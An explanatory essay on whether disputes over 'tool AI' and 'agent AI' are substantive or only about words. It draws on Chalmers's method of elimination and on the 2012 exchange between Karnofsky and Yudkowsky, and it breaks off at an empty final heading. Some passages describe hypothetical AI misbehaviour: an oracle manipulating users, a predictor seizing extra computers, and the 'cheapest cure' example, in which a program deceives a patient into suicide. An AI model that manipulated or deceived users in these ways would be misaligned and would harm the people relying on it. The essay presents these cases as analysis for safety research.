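# Tool AI versus Agent AI: Which Disagreements Are Substantive and Which Are Verbal

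## What do people mean when they call an AI a tool, an oracle or an agent?

In AI safety writing, a tool AI is a system that works something out and leaves a person to decide what to do with the result. An agent AI is, roughly, a system that acts to achieve some goal. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. According to the EA Forum's entry *Tool AI*, people care about the distinction because some think tools would pose fewer risks than agents, so building tools might solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or remove the need to solve it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the best-known version of the idea in 2012. Researchers have argued ever since about whether it would work, and often about what the terms mean.

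Researchers still use the word "agent" in different ways. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a long report from Google DeepMind, that a question-answering language model in a persistent world "is an agent", one whose actions consist of text. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also describe a machine that answers questions, but argue that it can predict what agents do "without itself being an agent". Most of this second group work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

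People have already based plans and funding on these labels. LawZero, which describes its aim as "non-agentic AI", wants to use its predictor as a guardrail. The predictor would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimated risk was too high. This plan makes much less sense if the predictor turns out to have goals of its own. LawZero lists Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences among its early donors, and after a later grant from the Gates Foundation it put the total raised at more than $35 million. Legislators use related terms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" and partly by outputs, including predictions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

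### Bostrom's four types

The usual list of types comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts possible AI systems far more capable than people into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), notes for an online reading group on the book, summarizes most of the definitions, and the discussion below the notes includes some everyday examples.

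An oracle only answers questions. Bostrom's small-scale example is a pocket calculator, an oracle for arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A member of the reading group suggested the industrial robot as an example. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly towards very distant objectives. The same reader suggested automated trading systems and self-driving cars, and Grace points out that even an AI with an ordinary office job would count. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is a system that its makers did not design to be goal-directed, that is, to behave so as to bring about some outcomes and not others. A spreadsheet is a tool in this sense.

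These words classify systems by different features, so the types overlap. "Oracle" describes a system's output, "genie" and "sovereign" describe how broad its mandate is, and "tool" means that its makers did not design it to pursue goals. A calculator is both an oracle and a tool, but Bostrom also allows for an oracle that is a goal-directed agent and can act only by answering questions. One type can also do another's work. A genie's owner can use it only to answer questions, and an oracle can print step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done. Bostrom therefore locates the real difference in the precautions that each type permits. Engineers can restrict an oracle to one narrow channel of communication. A genie would be harder to confine, and confining a sovereign would take away most of the freedom to act that defines it.

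Grace tries to clarify these terms with two scales. One is goal-directedness, or how far a system acts on a set of preferences instead of reacting to stimuli or following rules. The other is oversight, or how much say people continue to have in what it does. Tools usually score low on the first and high on the second, but they don't have to. She imagines an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes good popular science books, unsupervised and without trying to reach any particular outcome. The example is useful because people often confuse the two scales when they call a system an "agent". Sometimes they mean that nobody is checking it, and sometimes that it is pursuing a goal.

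Other writers define these terms differently. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, renames the genie a "task-based AGI" and adds the condition that each order can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person at most mental work.) Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, limits tools to informational jobs such as classification and prediction, with people approving and executing every action. He uses "agent" to mean an autonomous system trained by reinforcement learning, which makes the training method part of his definition.

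### The textbook agent

Computer science students learn a much wider sense of "agent". *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2010), counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For a piece of software, keystrokes and network packets count as perceptions, and displaying something on a screen counts as an action. The chapter's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is in and whether there is dirt there. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise, it moves to the other square. A table with an action for every possible history of perceptions would describe the machine's behaviour completely, but it would not specify the program that produces the behaviour,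 since many different programs could produce the same table.

Russell and Norvig deliberately keep their textbook definition of an agent loose, offering it as a way of analysing systems and not of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone to understand calculators. Bostrom gives a calculator as an example of an oracle and also counts it as a tool. It therefore qualifies as an agent too under the textbook definition, though nobody involved disagrees about how it works.

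Russell and Norvig also have a narrower notion, the rational agent, which picks the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knew at the start. The designer chooses the measure and may choose badly. If the measure is the amount of dirt a vacuum cleaner picks up, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Measuring the number of clean squares instead removes the reward for doing this.

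### What the later arguments take for granted

Much of the debate concerns utility functions. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the more preferred. When outcomes are uncertain, one multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

expected utility of action a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

Which option has the highest expected utility depends on how utility is defined. Suppose a driver can take a motorway, which takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes otherwise, or a back road that always takes 45. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway has an expected utility of −42 and the back road −45, so the motorway is better. If utility is 1 for arriving within the hour and 0 for arriving later, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 and the back road 1, so the back road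 is better.

Some programs explicitly compute a number of this sort, while for others an observer fits one to the behaviour afterwards. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of LawZero's project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, starts from the decision-theory definition of a rational agent as one that acts *as though* it had beliefs and preferences. "As though" covers both cases, and people asking whether an AI "has" a utility function can easily confuse them.

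In most of these arguments, planning means a search in which the program generates possible courses of action, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and keeps the best. A navigation app does this with routes. The work needed for an exhaustive search grows very fast as the program looks further ahead. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a chess program that looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, faces 810,000 lines of play, and at eight moves it faces about 656 billion. Brute force fails in virtually every non-toy domain, as Genewein and colleagues note, and the gains have come from more efficient search, for instance by estimating how good a position is instead of playing it out.

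The search ends with a best-scoring option. Displaying that option or carrying it out is a further step, and Karnofsky's proposal depended on which of the two the system does. The search itself may be less harmless than this suggests. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's next discussion, asked whether search processes and goals are "basically the same".

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained in a different way. The training program takes a passage of existing text and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The program then adjusts the model's billions of internal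 numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this across a vast body of text. To generate text, software picks a token at random according to the trained model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The text exists before training begins, so the model's outputs during this stage do not change the right answer. But people wrote that text for their own purposes. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a predictor trained directly on it learns not only facts about the world but also how people use language to pursue goals.

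Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed answer with a reward. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come long after the move that earned it, as when a chess player gives up a piece and wins twenty moves later, so the method has to favour some actions that look bad in the short run. With chatbots, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they approve of more likely. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes today's most powerful systems as trained first to imitate human writing and then through rewards for approved answers.

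A reward of this kind depends on an output's effects, even if the only effect is on a rater's opinion. Bengio and colleagues believe this creates pressure to produce outputs that steer the world instead of honest answers, and their design never trains the predictor on the consequences of its answers.

A model is also distinct from its scaffold. A trained model is a large file of numbers. It produces probabilities for the next token when given text, and it does nothing between calls. The scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is ordinary code around the model. *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page from the software company Modular, lists the scaffold's jobs: keeping the record of the conversation, offering the model tools, executing approved actions, returning the results and deciding whether to call the model again.

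Say a user wants a table at a restaurant. The model outputs a line of text that names a search tool and a query. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. On the next call, the model outputs a booking request, and the scaffold sends it. Without the booking tool, the same model could only advise the user on where to eat. Fornasiere and colleagues call the actions open to a system its affordances. A weighing scale, for example, can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.

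Developers can place decisions in the model or in the code that runs it, called the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends giving its model Claude a tool for running code, so that the model, rather than the harness, determines which results to keep and which to pass on. LawZero's design limits the model to prediction and puts any agency the system needs into explicit code that people can audit. Whether "the AI" is an agent may therefore depend on whether the term refers to the model alone or to the model together with its harness.

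### Different words or different predictions?

The two statements from 2026 may differ only over whether printing an answer counts as acting, with no disagreement about what a given question-answering machine would do. If so, shared definitions would settle the matter. But Genewein and colleagues also write that an oracle whose only goal was to minimize its future prediction error would have an incentive to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under stated assumptions, their training method is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. These claims are about how machines will behave, and can be stated without the word "agent". They may still concern different machines, trained in different ways, in which case they could both be true.

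It is also unclear whether the opposing sides in the exchanges that followed Karnofsky's proposal are describing the same systems in different words or predicting different things.

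## How can one tell whether a dispute is only about words?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers sets out the tests that later philosophers have mostly built on or argued with. He begins with a story from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them, and some people are arguing over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James tells them that it depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south and west of it and then to the north again, he does. If they mean being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he does not, because he is in front of it the whole time. James thinks that once they have made this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

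### Chalmers's definition

Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly in virtue of a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. The disagreement about the word has to explain the dispute, not merely cause it. If two people quarrel over a word, come to dislike each other and then contradict each other about everything else, the later quarrels aren't verbal. A rough check is to ask whether the parties, if they were reasonable, would still disagree about the sentence once they agreed about the word. If so, the dispute is substantive.

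On a simpler definition, a dispute is verbal when the two sides use the same sentence to make different claims, and each would accept the other's claim if they understood it. Chalmers calls such disputes narrowly verbal, but thinks the definition leaves out too much. If everyone in James's story intends to use "go round" the way English speakers generally do, and English speakers use it in only one way, then both sides are making claims about the same thing, and one side is wrong. But that side is wrong about English, not about the squirrel, so the argument is as pointless as before. Chalmers calls this dispute broadly verbal, and from then on he uses "verbal" in this broad sense.

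Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, repeats a more realistic example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Guido, a German speaker, denies that more than seven billion people are alive, because he thinks the English "billion" means a million million, as the German "Billion" does. He means to speak ordinary English, so what he says is false, but his belief about the size of the world's population is correct. People who argue about AI can easily make the same kind of mistake, since many of them intend to use "agent" in its standard technical sense and may be wrong about what that sense is.

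Disputes can also be partly verbal. In an example from *Words Matter* (Vermeulen 2013), Hanna says that John doesn't have a car. Muriel, who has confused "car" with "cat", insists that he does. Muriel also believes that John has just bought a BMW, so she and Hanna would still disagree if her English were corrected.

Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and what else they agree on. Two people could have a substantive dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel" if they agreed that he was going round some animal but one of them thought it was a mouse. For this reason, Chalmers denies that questions are verbal in themselves. One can't ask whether "Is an oracle an agent?" is a verbal question, only whether two particular people are having a verbal dispute about it. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, argues that whether two people are talking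 past each other is logically independent of whether their question is substantive. The size of the world's population, for example, is still a substantive question despite Guido's confusion.

Some verbal disputes are important, such as when a court has to decide what counts as murder. A verbal dispute is merely verbal if nothing important depends on how people use the word. Chalmers suggests asking "what turns on this?" to spot such disputes, but a dispute can be pointless without being about words. For example, two people could argue about whether the number of odd digits in the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd or even.

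### Banning the word

People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so it would be awkward if the only way to find a verbal dispute were to compare definitions. Chalmers's method of elimination avoids this. For a dispute over a sentence S that may be verbal because of a word T, it goes as follows:

1. Ban the use of T. It saves time to ban its undisputed synonyms as well, and the parties may not talk about the word T either.
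2. Look for a sentence S′, in the remaining vocabulary, over which the parties disagree non-verbally and which is part of their dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. The parties can now argue about S′.
4. If there is no such sentence, the original dispute was wholly verbal, unless the ban has left the parties with no words for what they disagree about.

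Chalmers contrasts two disputes. In the first, two people disagree over whether O. J. Simpson, the American football player whom a jury acquitted of murder in 1995, was a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. In the second, two people disagree over whether Pluto is a planet. If they stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left for them to disagree about, since they may have the same beliefs about Pluto's size, orbit and everything else astronomers have measured.

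In step 2, S′ is roughly "part of" the dispute over S if reasonable parties who agreed that S′ is true would also agree that S is true, and those who agreed that S′ is false would also agree that S is false. The sentence about the knife meets this test. But the parties in the Pluto case might disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition in their use of terms, and settling that might settle the argument about Pluto. Chalmers excludes substitutes of this kind because they would end the argument only by settling how to use the word "planet".

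### Numbering the meanings

When two sides disagree about what something is and each has a definition, Chalmers uses a special form of the method that he calls the subscript gambit. He bans the disputed word, gives each definition its own numbered term, and asks what the two sides still disagree about.

Chalmers's main example is free will. Compatibilists believe that people could have free will even if earlier events fully determined everything they did, and incompatibilists deny this. One party might define freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom-1), and the other as the ability to ultimately originate one's choices (freedom-2). If they disagree about whether freedom-2 is necessary for moral responsibility, their dispute is substantive, and the definitions have made it clearer. If they instead agree that freedom-1 brings a limited kind of responsibility and has some value,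 and that freedom-2 would bring more responsibility and be very valuable, their dispute was probably verbal. Chalmers thinks that both kinds of dispute occur between actual philosophers.

Once the parties agree about what freedom-1 and freedom-2 involve and how valuable they are, only someone interested in the word for its own sake has a reason to keep arguing about which one is *really* freedom. Chalmers says this remaining question could be about how a community uses the word, which linguists can study, or about which concept people ordinarily think with, which psychologists can study, and he can't see what else it could be about.

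### When the words run out

The exception in step 4 matters most for very basic concepts. Suppose that two people agree on who did something, why they did it and what the consequences were, but disagree about whether it was right. If they stop using the word "right", they can still ask whether the person ought to have done it. If they also give up "ought" and every other moral word, they can't state their disagreement at all. Chalmers doesn't conclude that moral disputes are verbal, because the two people may only have run out of words for what they disagree about. He gives a similar example about whether mice are conscious, where the only substitutes are phrases such as "mice have experiences", which mean much the same.

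He calls such disputes bedrock disputes, and the concepts that give rise to them bedrock concepts. These concepts are so basic that one can't clarify a substantive dispute about them in more basic terms. He thinks people can rarely appeal to this exception. For example, if two people disagreed about whether an object was a car, but agreed on everything they could say about it without the word "car", nobody would suspect a deep disagreement. His tentative candidates for bedrock concepts include consciousness, some uses of "ought", existence, and location in space and time. But he has no foolproof way to identify them, and expects philosophers to disagree about the list.

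This leaves a possible loophole in disputes about AI. Chalmers mentions that other philosophers may want to add intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. Someone could therefore hold that whether a machine really has a goal is a further fact, beyond all the facts about how it works and what it will do. The method of elimination can't refute this view. It can only show that the disagreement is about this further fact and not about the machine's workings or behaviour.

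### Hirsch's and Jenkins's accounts

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, proposes a different test. A dispute is verbal if each side speaks the truth in the language of an imagined community where everyone talks as that side does. For example, an acquaintance of Hirsch's claimed that an ordinary drinking glass is a kind of cup. Hirsch imagines a community as much like ours as possible, except that everyone in it talks about cups as she does. If their word "cup" meant what ours means, they would be making a mistake we couldn't explain every time they called a glass a cup. Hirsch applies the principle of charity, which holds that an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it makes more of what a community says true or at least reasonable. The charitable interpretation is that their "cup" means any vessel designed for drinking from.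 "A glass is a cup" is then true in their language and false in ours, and the only question left is which language is plain English.

The test doesn't make every dispute verbal. A friend of Hirsch's believes that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground at a much greater speed than it was thrown at. A community of people who said this would be ignorant of basic physics rather than speaking a different language, and there are experiments that would make them take it back. Charity has to take into account what people would say given new evidence, as well as what they say now. Hirsch adds that with most familiar questions outside philosophy, such as whether there is life on other planets, we have no idea how to interpret both sides as being right. For disagreements about AI, his test suggests asking whether any experiment would make one side withdraw what they said.

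Chalmers finds Hirsch's test useful but thinks it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false while believing it to be true. One says she lied, because he thinks any false statement is a lie, but he would change his mind if he thought harder about the concept. Chalmers regards this as a verbal dispute. By Hirsch's test it apparently isn't, since moving each speaker to a community of people like himself need not change what "lie" means. Charity may also mislead us about bedrock concepts. If one community says that only humans are conscious and another says that flies are too, a charitable interpreter might conclude that they mean different things by "conscious", when they may be using the same concept and disagreeing about flies.

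Carrie Jenkins gives a more direct definition in *Merely Verbal Disputes* (2013), as quoted in Miller's *Merely verbal disputes and common ground* (2022). On her definition, two parties are having a merely verbal dispute if and only if they are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, do not disagree about its subject matter, and only appear to disagree because they use some relevant piece of language differently. The word "sincerely" excludes actors performing an argument on stage. A dispute can be "merely verbal" in this sense whether or not the disputed word is important, so the definition covers what Chalmers would simply call a verbal dispute.

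Miller objects that Jenkins doesn't explain how to identify the subject matter of a dispute. In his example, Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6 per cent of the vote, and Evan says that it was 69.8 per cent. They argue, but both figures are right, because Aidan is talking about the 2016 Democratic primary in Alaska and Evan about the one in Hawaii. To deal with such cases, Miller uses the idea of common ground, which is roughly what everyone in a conversation accepts and believes that the others accept. What each man says is already common ground, but the other doesn't realize this because of how it is put.

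Aidan and Evan would define every word they use the same way, but they have different elections in mind. People who argue about whether "advanced AI" would be dangerous can make the same mistake if one is picturing a language model and the other a program that learned to win games by trial and error. Chalmers's method also works here, because banning the phrase "the election" would make Aidan and Evan each name a state.

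### Objections to the method

Vermeulen's criticisms of the method of elimination are the most detailed. One concerns the rough guide to when S′ is part of the dispute over S. Half of the guide's condition is that agreeing that S′ is true would bring the parties to agree about S. In Vermeulen's example about the car, Hanna might restate her view by saying that John no longer has his Toyota. Muriel could agree with this and still think that he has a car, because he has the BMW. They would still disagree about the original sentence, even if the substitute really was part of their dispute. Vermeulen proposes dropping that half of the condition. This seems right, and it matters in practice because a dispute with several parts will usually continue after any one of them is settled.

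A second problem is harder to fix. Muriel says that John has bought a "beamer", which is German for a video projector, and Hanna, who is American, takes her to mean a BMW. Suppose they also disagree about whether John has bought a projector, which seems to be part of what they are arguing about. Even if Hanna came to agree that he had bought one, they still shouldn't agree that "John has bought a beamer" is true, because in English the word refers to a car. Vermeulen suggests looking instead at what each speaker meant by the sentence, but isn't sure how this would work. The problem seems limited, since Chalmers offered the condition only as an approximation, and Muriel and Hanna have at least found out what they really disagree about.

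Vermeulen's main complaint is that banning a word helps only the people who ban it. Two philosophers arguing over whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants may discover that they define "terrorism" differently, stop using the word and settle their differences. But everyone else will go on using it in several senses, and new verbal disputes will keep appearing. Vermeulen calls such disputes vital and thinks the remedy is to revise the word to suit the purposes of the debate, which is a form of conceptual engineering. Chalmers can accept most of this, since he agrees that what a word ought to mean can be a substantive question. His method of elimination shows what the parties to a particular dispute disagree about, and was not designed to repair the vocabulary of a whole field.

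Cohnitz raises a different worry, using an example from another of Chalmers's papers. Two apples are lying on an otherwise bare table. Humans say there are two objects on the table. Martians, who count any combination of objects as a further object, say there are three. The two species could introduce new terms and agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But the humans might still insist that m-objects don't really exist, and the Martians that they do. Cohnitz thinks this could happen because the two species have different basic concepts of existence, which neither can explain to the other. The dispute would then count as substantive by Chalmers's method. Cohnitz thinks they would still be talking past each other, and calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. A shallow one disappears once the parties distinguish the meanings of their words, but in a deep one at least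 one party can't acquire the concepts needed to draw the distinction.

He therefore suspects that the exception for bedrock concepts lets philosophers off too easily. Their disputes are usually about fundamental matters, so they can nearly always claim to have reached bedrock. Chalmers would presumably answer that they have to make this claim plausible, and that with most words they can't. In practice the two philosophers largely agree, since both would call a dispute verbal if it disappears when the parties introduce new terms. They disagree about disputes that persist when only very basic words are left, and most arguments about what an AI system will do never reach that point.

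The dispute over the substitute sentence may also be verbal. Two people who have stopped arguing about free will and started arguing about moral responsibility may mean different things by "moral responsibility". Chalmers advises repeating the procedure and banning that phrase too, until the parties find a sentence that they clearly understand in the same way, agree about everything, or reach bedrock. This may seem circular, because step 2 already requires the parties to recognize a non-verbal disagreement. Chalmers accepts that the method is neither a definition nor a mechanical procedure. It uses clearly verbal and clearly substantive cases to help decide the unclear ones. There may be no mechanical procedure. *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) argues that four principles for telling genuine disagreements from verbal ones, each plausible by itself, are incompatible.

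### "Taboo Your Words"

People who discuss AI online were using a similar method before Chalmers's paper came out. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published the blog post *Taboo Your Words*, named after a party game in which players have to get a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. The LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist taboo* describes the technique as banning a word and all its synonyms, so that people have to spell out what they mean in that context.

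Yudkowsky's example is the question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. If they stop using the word "sound", Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it produces no auditory experiences, and they no longer contradict each other. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an argument in which Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to survive. Rewording their claims would not resolve that disagreement, because they expect to see different things.

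The same technique can reveal disagreements hidden by a shared word. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that there will be "Artificial Intelligence" within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expected to see without words such as "computers" or "think", they might find that they expected quite different things. Chalmers also allows that agreement can be merely verbal.

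The two methods differ in some ways. Yudkowsky wants people to describe what they could observe and how things work inside, and in disputes about free will he recommends banning "choose", "decide" and "responsible" as well. Chalmers is happy for the parties to end up arguing about moral responsibility, and allows that a dispute can be substantive even if they expect to observe exactly the same things. The subscript gambit is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning against inventing a new word to replace the banned one, because a numbered term only abbreviates a definition that both parties have in front of them. They can replace the term with its definition whenever they like.

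### Three senses of "agent"

The definitions in the previous section suggest at least three meanings of "agent" that it will help to keep apart:

- **Agent-1:** any system whose outputs affect its surroundings.
- **Agent-2:** a system that carries out its plans without a person approving each step.
- **Agent-3:** a system whose outputs are selected because of the effects they are expected to have on the world.

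Agent-1 is close to the textbook sense, though Russell and Norvig also require an agent to perceive its environment. Agent-2 concerns oversight and agent-3 concerns goals, and Katja Grace put the two on separate scales. A system can be an agent-3 without being an agent-2, such as a program that works out which wording of an advertisement will sell the most but sends nothing until a person approves it.

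Suppose Rosa says "A thermostat is an agent" and Tom says "No, it isn't." They are talking about the same device. As the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. When the room is warm enough, the strip bends back and the heating goes off. Rosa learned the word "agent" from a computer science textbook. Tom uses it only for things that predict the results of their actions.

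Having banned "agent", they can go through the numbered terms. They agree the thermostat is an agent-1, because it affects its surroundings by heating the room. Nobody approves each flick of the switch, but they agree the thermostat has no plans to carry out, so it is not an agent-2. They hesitate over agent-3. Tom says the thermostat doesn't select anything, while Rosa points out that the manufacturer chose this mechanism for its effect on the room. This may be another verbal dispute, so they ban "select" too. They agree that the manufacturer predicted how the switch would affect the temperature, and that the metal strip predicts nothing. They also expect the thermostat to behave the same way in any room.

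Rosa and Tom now have nothing left to disagree about, and neither believes the thermostat has some further property that they have no words for, so their dispute was wholly verbal. It was also merely verbal, unless something depends on the word, as it might if a law required every owner of an "agent" to have a licence.

If Rosa and Tom had different beliefs about the thermostat, the same two sentences could express a substantive dispute. Suppose the thermostat is electronic. Rosa thinks it forecasts the room's temperature under each possible setting and picks the setting with the best forecast, while Tom thinks it follows a fixed timetable. They could then settle at least part of their argument by reading its code.

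## What did Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2012?

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (Karnofsky, 2012), a long critique of the organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute worked on what its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called Friendly AI, a powerful AI whose goals are good for people. As part of the critique, Karnofsky argued for tool AI and objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. Yudkowsky replied a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012).

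### Google Maps as a model

Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program doesn't drive the car and has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road. Karnofsky thought all the software he knew of either worked like this or could easily be set up to. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

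Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and other actions that would score well. An agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can choose which second step to write. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any.

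Karnofsky concluded that describing a tool as "wanting" something is "a category error", since neither of its instructions tells it to maximize anything. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately. People could inspect its reasoning and use it to test a utility function before giving that function to an agent. He thought it might even help them so much with the theory of Friendly AI that all earlier work on the subject would become irrelevant.

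### The program, line by line

Karnofsky had already sketched such a program in 2011, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute's work. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), although most of it consists of emails. With simpler names, the program looks like this:

```
score_rule = build_score_rule(request)
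for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = score_rule(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that the program would interpret requests about as well as a person does. The second line starts a loop through a fixed list of actions, and the program predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data too large for any person to process. Karnofsky imagined that scientists would discover how people make predictions and run the same method on much better hardware. The program then scores the predicted outcome and stores the action if it beats the best so far. The last line displays the highest-scoring action, broken down into parts, with predictions for different times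 and under different assumptions.

For example, suppose a user asks for the fastest way to the airport, and the program predicts that three routes will take 50, 40 and 45 minutes. If the score is minus the number of minutes, the loop stores the 50-minute route, replaces it with the 40-minute route and rejects the 45-minute route. The program then reports the 40-minute route. If a programmer replaced `report` with an instruction to drive it, the rest of the code could stay the same.

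Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him, and Tallinn chose `predict`. He said it hid all the potential problems, because it would have to be as capable as a general intelligence. A program trying to answer a very hard question might, for instance, take over more computers to work on it. Karnofsky replied that anyone who compares several options has to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that people do this safely all the time. He saw `predict` as only a formula applied to data. However, he accepted that adding a simple loop would probably turn the program into one that acts.

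Karnofsky and Tallinn both thought they disagreed about more than words. Karnofsky attributed their differences to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would use a tool AI. Tallinn thought they had found a concrete disagreement about probabilities. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99 per cent confident that, barring disasters, the first AGI would be a tool AI, would have no harmful side effects, and would not be used to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent.

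### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". Karnofsky had told Tallinn that he thought of the program as a form of oracle, so the change of name was not itself a disagreement. In 2012 he contrasted tools with oracles only because he thought the institute's oracles were agents locked in a box, or agents with a carefully designed goal of being helpful.

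Yudkowsky's main objection was that the design sounds simple only when described in English. People can easily imagine someone showing them a plan instead of carrying it out, but a programmer has to write something like a procedure that models the user and the world, predicts how closely the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis. Yudkowsky called four components of Karnofsky's sketch "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the method of finding a good plan without trying every action, and the explanation of that plan to the user.

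Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show why finding plans is hard. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns does to the cube. Yet it took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. For open-ended problems, no program could check every possible action, as Karnofsky's loop does, so the plan a program finds would depend on its search method as well as its scoring rule.

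Explaining the plan might be just as hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky thought that trying to fix this by making understandability part of the scoring rule would cause new problems, and he used an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur to show how.

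### The cheapest cure

In the example, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease most cheaply. The program answers that the patient can't get rid of it, will die soon, and should regard this report as 99.999 per cent reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which will eliminate the disease at no cost.

Whether Karnofsky's program could give this answer depends on what `predict` calculates. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that it could estimate either what would happen if people carried out an action or what would happen if the program displayed it. In the notation used earlier for expected utility, these are different sums:

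value of plan a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given that people carry out a) × U(o)

value of message m = sum over outcomes o of P(o given that the user reads m) × U(o)

Suppose the program awards 100 points if the disease is gone and subtracts one point for every $1,000 spent. A treatment that costs $20,000 and works 90 per cent of the time has an expected score of 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70. Doing nothing scores 0, because the patient still has the disease. The program therefore recommends the treatment under the first formula. Under the second formula, with the same scoring rule and medical facts, recommending the treatment scores 70 if the patient is sure to follow the advice, but the hopeless message scores 100.

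Requiring accurate reports would not rule out the message, since the patient does die soon after reading it. If the program scored only the final outcome, it might tell the patient a useful lie. If it scored the patient's happiness, it might favour persuading the patient to take drugs. Programmers could add a large penalty for death, but they would have to think of every bad outcome in advance. Yudkowsky wanted to show that "Just make suggestions" is an English phrase that is hard to turn into a safe program, not to predict any particular failure.

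### Readers ban the words

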